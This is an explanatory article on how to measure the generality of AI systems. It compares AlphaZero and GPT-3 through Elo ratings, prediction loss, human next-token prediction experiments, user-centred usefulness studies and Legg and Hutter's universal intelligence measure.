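# How to measure how general a language model is

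## Text prediction and game playing around 2020

A language model is a computer program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. People use language models for many tasks, including translating, answering questions and writing software. This variety makes it hard to measure how much more general one model is than another, or than a very different kind of program. Researchers have proposed several ways to quantify generality, which differ in what they compare, which tasks they count and how they combine the results.

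Two systems from around 2020 show why generality is hard to measure. DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go better than any program before it and could do nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-3 would attempt almost any task a user could put in writing, but many of its answers were bad. Both systems had published scores, but the scores had no common unit, so nobody could use them to tell which system was closer to general intelligence. Language models have improved greatly since then. By 2026 the leading ones write and test working software, operate other programs and handle images as well as text. The weaknesses of GPT-3 described below are those of a 2020 model.

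### How AlphaZero learns a game

Chess programs before AlphaZero depended on human expertise. The programmers of Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer championship, wrote down features of a position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and many rules to help the program search tens of millions of positions a second. AlphaZero began with the rules of the game and random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search.

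The network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move (call these p) and a single number v that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program searches ahead by running 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position. The simulations favour moves that have a high probability in p, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.

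AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then changes the parameters θ so as to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network gave a position the value 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the value. Suppose the search put all its weight on one move, to which the network had given a probability of only 0.25. The second term is −log 0.25, about 1.39 with natural logarithms, and training raises the probability of that move. The last term keeps the parameters from growing large. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better targets in the next game. For chess, training took nine hours and used 44 million games, generated by 5,000 specialised chips.

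*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reported the final evaluation of AlphaZero. In a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program.

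DeepMind produced these results with one algorithm, but trained a separate network for each of the three games, and the networks have different formats. The chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves on an 8 by 8 board, while the Go network chooses among 362 moves (one for each point of a 19 by 19 board, plus a pass). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

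### Elo ratings

DeepMind tracked AlphaZero's progress with Elo ratings, a scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10 to the power −0.5 is 0.316, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or 0.76, which is about 76 points from 100 games.

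The Elo formula can also convert an expected score into a rating lead. AlphaZero won 155 and drew 839 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 574.5 points, and an expected score of 0.5745 corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Its 61% in Go corresponds to a lead of 78 points. In shogi its lead was at least 406 points, counting every game it did not win as a loss.

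The size of each AlphaZero lead depends on the strength of the opponent and on the game, so we can't conclude from the leads that AlphaZero was better at shogi than at chess. Frequent draws between strong chess players shrink the Elo scale compared with shogi or Go, as Silver and colleagues remark. An Elo rating compares a player only with others in the same pool for the same game, so a rating of 3,000 in chess has no relation to a rating of 3,000 in Go.

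### Next-token prediction and its loss

GPT-3 was trained to predict text, without an opponent or a final result. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If the text is "she filled the" and the next word is "kettle", a model that gave "kettle" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the whole text. This average is the cross-entropy, which *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the standard loss for training language models. The second term in AlphaZero's training formula is also a cross-entropy, calculated over moves instead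 of tokens.

Researchers often convert the loss into a perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and reported that it had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, against 35.8 for the best earlier model under the same conditions. These perplexities correspond to losses of 3.02 and 3.58. They chose the Penn Tree Bank because it is older than the modern internet, whereas several other commonly used text collections had ended up in GPT-3's training data.

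A loss is also meaningful only for a particular collection of text, because some text is harder to predict than other text, however good the predictor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) splits the expected loss into the entropy of the source, which no predictor can beat on average, and an excess that shrinks as the predictor gets more data. If the next word in a text is always one of two, with equal chances, a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.69. If one of the two words instead comes up nine times in ten, a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.33, less than half as much, even though it is no better a predictor.

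### From one training task to many uses

Before GPT-3, a trained predictor typically needed fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of one task, to translate or answer questions well. OpenAI had reason to think that size alone might help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law with model size, amount of data and computation, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

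GPT-3, published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. Training took a large amount of computation, but the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* put it at only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system.

Brown and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They relied on few-shot prompting, in which the user writes some worked examples into the model's input, adds a new case and lets the model continue the text. The parameters stay as they were. GPT-3's input had room for 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. A very short prompt for a fill-in-the-blank exercise might look like this:

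> The soup was cold, so Ana heated the ____. → soup
>
> Tom had lost his key and could not open the ____. → door
>
> The bicycle had a flat tyre, so Mia pumped up the ____. →

As in training, the model computes probabilities for the next token, here the one after the last arrow. Each earlier arrow in the input precedes one word that completes the sentence before it, so a good predictor will put most of its probability on a single fitting word, "tyre", and this prediction serves as the answer. Without the examples, the input doesn't indicate that the user wants exactly one word, and the model spreads probability over other sensible continuations. On a test of this type, examples in a similar format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%, although a single example lowered it, perhaps because the model needed several to pick up the pattern.

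If the user replaces these lines with English sentences and their French translations, the model translates with the same parameters. Brown and colleagues also tested it on question answering, three-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and using a made-up word after seeing it defined once. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, reported that other users got the model to produce poetry, chess moves and code for web pages.

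Dale was much less impressed by GPT-3's reliability. Longer outputs could drift into gibberish, and many of the impressive samples were the best of several attempts. *The Guardian*, for example, had pieced together a much-discussed article from eight outputs. His main worry was that GPT-3 often answered questions correctly but also often answered them incorrectly, and a user who did not already know the answer could not tell the difference.

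### Why the two scores do not convert

An Elo rating summarises the results of games between players, while a prediction loss summarises the probabilities that a model gave to the words of a text. AlphaZero has no output for words, so its loss on the Penn Tree Bank is undefined rather than bad. GPT-3 could write down chess moves, so in principle it could earn a chess rating, but that rating would describe only its chess. Although the training formulas for AlphaZero and GPT-3 both contain a cross-entropy, a loss of 1.39 over chess moves is not comparable to a loss of 1.39 over English words, because the two prediction problems are unrelated.

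Brown and colleagues found that improvements in loss went together with consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks, so within one family of models, a lower loss probably means better performance on other tasks. But they established this by running the models on those tasks, and they could not have learned from the loss alone which tasks GPT-3 could do or how well. *The Scaling Hypothesis* goes further and claims that no one would expect the variety of what GPT-3 wrote from the raw figures for the Penn Tree Bank and similar tests. That is one enthusiast's judgement, but it is consistent with how the loss is calculated. The loss is an average over billions of tokens, so it barely changes when a model becomes able to do one rare and interesting thing.

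Elo ratings have no comparable link to performance on other tasks. AlphaZero's chess rating rose over hours of training, but the chess network got no better at Go.

### Capability and generality

Part of the difficulty is that "closer to general intelligence" mixes two properties, capability and generality, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. Capability is how difficult a task the system can do. Generality is how evenly its success is spread across different kinds of task, up to a given difficulty.

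| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | AlphaZero's chess network | No system in 2020 |
| Weak | A beginner-level chess program | GPT-3 |

Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero* that AI systems could master a specific skill to a very high standard but often failed when the task changed slightly.

The table is crude, and a system's place in it depends on which tasks you consider. General game-playing programs, which can play many games without being rebuilt for each, were still comparatively weak in 2018. They belong in the same cell as GPT-3 if the tasks are board games, though they are narrow compared with the full range of things people do. GPT-3 came close to the best fine-tuned systems on some language tasks and did poorly on others, so "weak" describes an average of very uneven results.

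Anyone who wants to replace the four cells with a single scale must first decide what to compare. The AlphaZero algorithm learned three games, but each trained network plays only one. GPT-3 is a single network, but what it can do varies with the examples in its input.

The choice of tasks and their weights can also be enough to determine which system scores higher. Suppose a test has three board games and seven text tasks, all weighted equally. If the AlphaZero algorithm gets full marks on the games, GPT-3 gets half marks on the text tasks, and both get zero on everything else, AlphaZero scores 30% and GPT-3 scores 35%. Replacing one text task with a fourth board game that AlphaZero can learn raises its score to 40% and lowers GPT-3's to 30%, even though neither system has changed.

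How the scores are combined matters just as much. Those percentages are plain averages, so a high score in one area can make up for a zero in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, gives both systems zero on both versions of the test because each system scores zero in at least one area.

Difficulty also has to be measured. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people but trivial for a pocket calculator, so a scale based on human success rates will order tasks differently from one based on the computation they require. Elo ratings avoid this problem because the difficulty depends on the opponents, but they only work for tasks that have opponents.

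A scale can measure either finished skill or the ability to learn. AlphaZero's chess network was trained on 44 million practice games. GPT-3 could pick up a new exercise from a few dozen examples, but only after training on 300 billion tokens of text, some of which may have contained the same exercise. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Researchers can measure finished skill without settling that question, but they have to settle it to work out how much practice a system needed to learn a task.

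## Whether to compare networks, training methods or people using a model

AlphaZero scored 30% and GPT-3 scored 35% on the made-up ten-task test above, but AlphaZero was scored as a training method and GPT-3 as a single network. AlphaZero got credit for three games, each of which needs its own network. Its chess network alone would score 10%, well below GPT-3.

### Networks and training methods

A trained network is a fixed set of parameters, so it is fairly clear what belongs to it. If we compare trained networks, GPT-3 is much broader than the chess network, which only plays chess, because a new prompt is enough to give GPT-3 a new task.

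Comparing the methods is less conclusive. AlphaZero's method needs a game with a final result and rules that a computer can simulate. GPT-3's method needs many sequences to predict, which don't have to be text. *The Scaling Hypothesis* mentions two other OpenAI systems of the time, iGPT for images and Jukebox for music. Each has its own network, so prediction also produced one network per kind of data.

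Neither training method transfers directly to the other's tasks. AlphaZero learns from whether it won or lost a game, and writing an email has no such result. A predictor can train on records of chess games, but its training loss falls whenever it predicts the recorded move, even if that move was a blunder.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same method. DeepMind's next game-playing program, MuZero, learned without being given the rules, which AlphaZero needed, and it also played video games. If MuZero counts as the same method, the method is much more general. But if the method is defined as broadly as "adjust a neural network's parameters to reduce an error", it also includes GPT-3, which leaves no separate methods to compare.

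DeepMind chose to train a separate network for each game AlphaZero played. Its later system Gato, described in the section on games, used a single network for both games and text.

### People against models at next-token prediction

GPT-3 looks less general if we treat text prediction as a game. The player sees the beginning of a text, guesses the next token and gets a point if the guess is right. Then the real token appears and the player guesses again. GPT-3 trained for this one game, much as AlphaZero's chess network trained for chess, and we can ask whether it also beats people at its game.

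Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website where people guessed the next token in texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Sixty people, some from the researchers' laboratory and some from a Facebook group, earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, was more accurate than every human player.

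Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Still, 500 guesses is very little training, and nobody knows how good a person could get after years of it. Token prediction has no human champions to compare a model with, whereas AlphaZero beat programs that were already far stronger than human champions. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might learn to beat fairly small models, but that even the best would very probably lose to much larger ones.

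People may also have had trouble because many tokens are fragments of words. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, which were 62% of the total. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the fragments.

A language model's training loss depends on the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens, not just on which token it ranks first. No person can write down 50,000 probabilities, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity indirectly. In each round, participants saw a piece of text and two tokens, one from the original and one that GPT-2 small had generated. They rated how likely it was that a given token was the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%.

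Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and "tyre" is the correct one. Someone who gives "tyre" 80% against "wheel" considers "wheel" a quarter as likely. If the same person gives "tyre" 90% against "seat", then "seat" is a ninth as likely. The person's probability for "tyre" is

1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/9) = 0.73

With a real vocabulary, the sum has about 50,000 terms, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated it from tokens that GPT-2 small generated, correcting for how likely the model was to generate each one.

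Fifty-four people took part, and their estimated perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is weaker evidence than the first. Some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at assigning exact probabilities, which would make them look like worse predictors than they are. But the method also tends to underestimate the loss of any predictor that differs a lot from GPT-2 small, which would make people look better than they are. The first experiment has fewer of these problems, and it found a large gap.

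GPT-3 was better at this prediction game than people, at least those with little practice, but that did not make it a better writer. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 even though GPT-2 predicts better. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to give a suitable probability to every plausible one.

### Whether text prediction is a narrow task

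Calling GPT-3 a narrow player assumes that text prediction is one task. Chess positions are all of one kind, but a text can be a recipe, a court ruling or a proof, and predicting each takes different knowledge. Whether we count text prediction as one task or thousands depends partly on how we describe it.

The forum post *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is naive* argues that GPT models are more general than human tests suggest, because they predict the next word better than people do. People design tests around the few predictions that matter to them, such as the country that follows "Nairobi, the capital of", while the training loss gives the same weight to predicting "capital" after "the". The post is right about the loss, but being slightly better than people at predicting millions of unremarkable words doesn't obviously make a system general. The post also acknowledges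 that it has no principled measure of generality, so its conclusion is hard to check.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by Gwern, gives a more detailed argument by describing what a model has to learn as its loss falls. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character (loss is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2). Learning how often each letter and the space occur brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, whole sentences begin to make sense.

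After that, each improvement in the loss is tiny but may require a new ability. Gwern's example is a sentence saying that Janelle "ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Most sentences contain no such choice, so the effect on the average loss is smaller still. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or of what happens to ice cream in a freezer, affects the average even less. Gwern argues that a model can't remove these last errors without understanding what the text is about.

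Gwern didn't find this convincing at first, because learning such things from text might have needed more text than exists, or a model too large to build. GPT-3 changed his mind by seeming to show that models gain the abilities at an affordable size.

One step of the argument compares models with people. Gwern put human prediction at about 0.7 bits per character, better than any model of the time, and asked how a model that predicted as well as a person could fail to understand everything a person does. The experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues makes this step doubtful. Their token accuracies don't convert into bits per character, but if GPT-2 already predicted better than people while writing worse, then a model that predicts as well as people doesn't necessarily understand as much as they do. The rest of the argument doesn't need this comparison, because a model can keep reducing its loss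 after it predicts better than people.

### Whether GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) agreed with most of Gwern's argument. He accepted that larger models would keep reducing their loss, that this might continue until only the true randomness of text remained, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of all human abilities. But none of this establishes how much smarter a model gets when it is made ten times larger. The important abilities might all depend on a last small reduction in loss that no affordable model will ever achieve. Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2, but nost did not think they had shown this.

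His main objection was to testing by prompt. To do well on a prompt, a model has to work out which task the user means and then do it. Larger models get better at both, but people tend to credit the whole improvement to being better at doing the task. For example, the experimenter janus had found that GPT-3, when asked to translate French without any examples, often returned a blank line or a French phrase instead of attempting a translation. Examples improved the results, but a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to learn French from. The examples probably just showed a model that could already translate that the user wanted a translation.

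Nost also compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an earlier language model about 500 times smaller. He noted that GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper as BERT-Large did after fine-tuning. Either prompting had revealed only a small part of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added very little, and he thought nobody knew which.

Some apparent leaps in ability also looked more gradual when Nost measured them differently. OpenAI researchers had reported that small models answered "George Washington" no matter which early president they were asked for, and that only models with billions of parameters got the order right. Nost gave the smaller GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at the probabilities for each next name. The correct name was often among the ten most likely, even when it wasn't first.

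In the discussion below the post, janus replied that gradual improvement can still produce sudden gains in usefulness. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.003% of its attempts. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Two models that seem almost equally good from one word to the next may therefore differ greatly in which long tasks they can do.

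This reply weakens the case against scale more than nost's other evidence strengthens it. By November 2021, nost had withdrawn part of the post. A newer method, which trains a model's input instead of writing it by hand, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, so hand-written prompts had not shown everything the models could do. Early results from a large collection of tests had also included some sudden jumps in performance at around 100 billion parameters.

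He forecast that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. That is hard to reconcile with later models that write and test working software. However, developers also trained these models in ways other than text prediction, so their success doesn't show what prediction alone would have achieved.

Janus reported that the same network, GPT-3, sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary language, 50% with ten examples and 76% when the prompt looked like Python code. The 76% figure is the best of the three for measuring what the network can do, though a better prompt might raise it. Someone without programming experience will probably get results closer to 28%.

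When a person searches for a good prompt, nost wrote, the test measures a "(human + machine) super-system" rather than the machine alone. Software can play a similar role. The choice of harness considerably changes the score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which a later section covers.

### People working with GPT-3

One way to deal with the person's contribution is to measure it. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), Casares, Loe and colleagues compared people who had GPT-3's help with people who did the same tasks alone. They objected that published results usually came from selected tasks, the best available prompts and a lenient reading of the answers. An ordinary user has to write the prompt, find the answer in the output and check it, which all takes time.

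Their formulas add up the costs on each side. The full versions average over all the prompts and answers that people might produce. For one person who uses one form of prompt on n similar items, they reduce to

without the model: n × (L + βG)

with the model: αD + n × (L′ + γ(W + U) + δV)

L and L′ are losses, which measure how far the result falls short of a fully useful one, on a scale from 0 to 1. G is the time it takes to do an item unaided. D is the time spent devising the prompt, which the user does only once. W is the time spent fitting each new item into the prompt, U is the time spent extracting the answer, and V is the time spent checking it. The Greek letters are weights that put time and quality on one scale.

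Suppose a person gets equally good results with or without a model, and every second counts the same. An item takes 30 seconds unaided. With the model, devising the prompt takes 60 seconds, and each item then takes 25 seconds: 10 to enter it, 5 to extract the answer and 10 to check it. Three items therefore take 90 seconds alone and 135 with the model. The model saves time only beyond 12 items, so the same network can help someone who does the task every day but slow down an occasional user.

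Casares and colleagues recruited volunteers through social networks and internet forums and randomly divided them into two groups. The 36 people in one group wrote 432 prompts for GPT-3, which the researchers ran. Each person then received the answers to their own prompts, extracted the useful part and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. The 34 people in the other group did the tasks themselves and rated their own answers in the same way. The researchers converted the ratings to losses, so that a 5 became 0, a 3 became 0.5 and a 1 stayed 1.

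There were four tasks with three items each:

- The numeric task was to work out a price after discounts.
- The communication task was to write an email telling a customer how an investment had turned out.
- The reasoning task was to propose a recipe for a given set of ingredients and utensils.
- The writing task was to write a song about animals for a two-year-old.

The researchers chose one task from each of four areas in a standard classification of human mental abilities. The table gives the average losses and compares the median times. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

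| Task | Loss with GPT-3 | Loss unaided | p-value for loss | Time with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.000008 | Longer (p < 0.0000002) |
| Communication | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.00011 | Longer (p = 0.01) |
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.9 | Longer (p < 0.0000002) |
| Writing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.9 | No clear difference (p = 0.33) |

On the numeric and communication tasks, people took longer and got worse results with GPT-3 than without it. On the recipes, they took longer and rated the results about as useful. On the songs, GPT-3 gave them no advantage and no clear disadvantage. Casares and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was far from being a general-purpose system in ordinary use.

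The losses for recipes were equal, but the answers differed. People who worked alone usually just named a dish. GPT-3 often wrote out a whole recipe, but included ingredients that were not on the list.

In the communication task, a third of the prompts lacked information that GPT-3 needed to write the email, compared with at most 14% in any other task. No model could have written a correct email from those prompts, so part of the loss of 0.59 is due to the people who wrote them. Including that part is reasonable when measuring how useful GPT-3 was to its users, but it means the 0.59 is not a score for GPT-3 alone.

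### Failing to understand and failing to solve

Casares and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-3 failed because it lacked the ability to do a task or because it misinterpreted what the user wanted. They proposed looking at the easiest items. If a model interprets the request correctly, its loss should be close to zero on items that need almost no ability and should rise as the items get harder. A high loss on the easiest items therefore suggests a problem other than lack of ability.

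For this analysis, the researchers used ratings by a member of their team, because the volunteers tended to rate correct answers to very simple questions as not very useful. On the easiest discount problems, such as finding the price under a two-for-one offer, the average loss was 0.71, and it rose with the number of operations. The researchers took the 0.71 as a sign that GPT-3 often did not understand the command. The other three tasks showed no clear trend with difficulty, so the method could not separate the two causes there.

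Even for the discounts, the conclusion is uncertain. By their own account, a high loss on easy items can mean that a model doesn't understand, that it has no ability at all, or both. GPT-3 may simply have been bad at this kind of arithmetic. Researchers could test this by giving it the same sums in several different forms. If one form brought the loss close to zero, GPT-3 could do the sums and the original wording had caused the high loss. The number-sorting results suggest that wording can make that much difference, although they concern another task.

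The study has other limits. Four tasks are a very small sample of what people do, and 70 volunteers from internet forums do not represent users in general. One group rated a machine's output while the other rated its own work, and people often overrate what they have made. The volunteers wrote all their prompts before seeing any answers, so they could not correct a prompt that had failed. In normal use they would have tried again, which takes more time but often gives a better result.

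The losses and times therefore apply to one version of GPT-3 and to people who were mostly new to it. Casares and colleagues expected the balance to change as models became more accurate and users learned how to write for them. They published the prompts so that others could run them on newer models. Doing so would show how the quality of the answers has changed, but not how long people now take, because they write prompts differently and can ask a model to correct itself. Current models can also work through long tasks on their own, so the time spent writing prompts probably matters less than it did and the time spent checking answers more.

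### Generality for a particular user

Several of the same researchers later turned the idea into a definition. Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), in *Your Prompt is My Command*, discuss models that handle images and sound as well as text. They call a system general for a particular person to the extent that the person can use it effectively, with the prompts that he or she would naturally write, on a wide range of tasks that he or she needs done. For a person h and a model M, the measure is

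V_h(M) = Σ P(t|h) × P(p|t, h, M) × v_h(M, t, p)

The sum runs over all tasks t and prompts p. The first factor is how likely the person is to need the task, the second is how likely they are to write that prompt for it, and the third is how useful the outcome is after subtracting its drawbacks. These include the ones in the earlier study and some new ones, such as the time it takes to learn how a system behaves and the harm a wrong answer can do.

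Suppose a model's emails are perfect, worth 1, when it gets a good prompt, and everything else it produces is worth 0. For a user who needs emails 80% of the time and writes a good prompt 90% of the time, V is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a user with the same needs who writes a good prompt half the time, V is 0.40. For a user who writes a good prompt 90% of the time but needs emails only 20% of the time, V is 0.18. V can also rise without any change to the network if people get better at prompting.

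Schellaert and colleagues ran no new experiments. The formula would be hard to fill in, because someone would have to find out which tasks each person needs done and what prompts that person would write. Averaging V over many users gives a single figure for a model, but it requires deciding which users to include and how much weight to give each.

Calling V a measure of generality is also a problem because the formula doesn't require a wide range of tasks, although their definition in words does. For a professional who wants a computer only for analysing chess positions, V would be close to 1 for AlphaZero's chess network and close to 0 for GPT-3. These values are a sensible guide to which system that person should use, but the chess network is still narrow. A measure of generality has to give weight to tasks that this user will never need.

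## Universal intelligence as a weighted sum over all tasks

We could also count every task that a computer can run and set their weights with a mathematical rule, instead of fitting the tasks to one user. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of it mathematically.

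### The formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, so whoever designs the environment also sets the goal. In a chess environment, the observations could be board positions, and the agent could receive a reward for winning.

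Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar each time it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The measure therefore covers learning as well as skill the agent already has.

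They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment may involve chance, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
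- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The programming language has to be fixed in advance.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit in the shortest program halves it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A long string of random coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself.

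There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that expects 58 will do badly on average if simple patterns are more common.

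A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with very intricate behaviour that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Its K is high, but every agent succeeds in it. The next section covers measures that other researchers have based on difficulty instead of complexity.

### Deep Blue against simple learners

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its expected reward V is very high in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation. This agent takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. They rank it above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments, while Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial ones.

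An agent that also remembers its previous action ranks higher still. Unlike the basic learner, it can learn to alternate between "up" and "down" in an environment that rewards only alternation. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer can run, ranks highest. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

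Legg and Hutter argued for this order in words and did not calculate scores. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, with K equal to 5, 10 and 15, and the third is chess. (Real chess would take many more bits.) A perfect chess specialist gets a reward of 1 in chess and 0 in the other two, while a weak generalist gets 0.2 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist adds | Generalist adds |
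|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.00625 |
| B | 10 | 0.000977 | 0 | 0.000195 |
| Chess | 15 | 0.0000305 | 0.0000305 | 0.0000061 |
| Total | | | 0.0000305 | 0.00645 |

The generalist scores about 211 times as much as the specialist, although it is bad at everything.

Environment A contributes 97% of the generalist's total. An agent that scored 0.21 in A and 0 in the other two would have a total of 0.00656 and outrank the generalist. So a high Υ doesn't require similar success across tasks, and the formula mixes capability with generality. The effect is weaker in the full sum because there are many more long programs than short ones, but the simplest environments still have a large influence.

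AlphaZero's chess network is in the same position as Deep Blue. AlphaZero's training method can't take part because it needs the rules of each game, and Legg and Hutter's agent receives only observations and rewards. MuZero fits the framework better, though it would miss any reward the environment gave while it was practising. GPT-3 could take part if someone wrote the observations and rewards as text and treated its continuation as the action, but its context holds only 2,048 tokens, so the early rounds would soon drop out.

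### How the programming language changes the ranking

The result of the example depends on the language we write the programs in. Suppose we switch to a language with a built-in command for chess, which gives chess a K of 2 and leaves the other two environments' values unchanged. Chess now has a weight of 0.25, so the specialist scores 0.25, while the generalist scores 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.03125 + 0.000977), or 0.056. The specialist's score is now more than four times the generalist's, although neither agent has changed.

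The choice of programming language can change a task's weight greatly, even though a well-known theorem limits how much it can change K. A program written in one general-purpose language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so K can change by no more than the length of the translator. But the weight is 2^−K, so each bit removed from K doubles the weight. Cutting K for chess from 15 bits to 2 multiplies its weight by 8,192, and the theorem allows this if the translator is 13 bits long, which is less than two bytes.

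Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the language was simple, and they thought the ranking of their basic learners was not very sensitive to natural choices of language.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of weights can distort the score. One of its constructions uses an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and another brings none. Suppose this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, and the remaining 0.1% is divided among all environments in their original proportions. These weights satisfy the definition because every environment still has some weight. Yet any agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the wrong one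 scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of programming language gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. Another choice gives AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, a score close to zero. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, so one fix would be to allow only natural ones. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" for this purpose. We could require short translators to and from some standard language, but then we have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural languages by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no solution.

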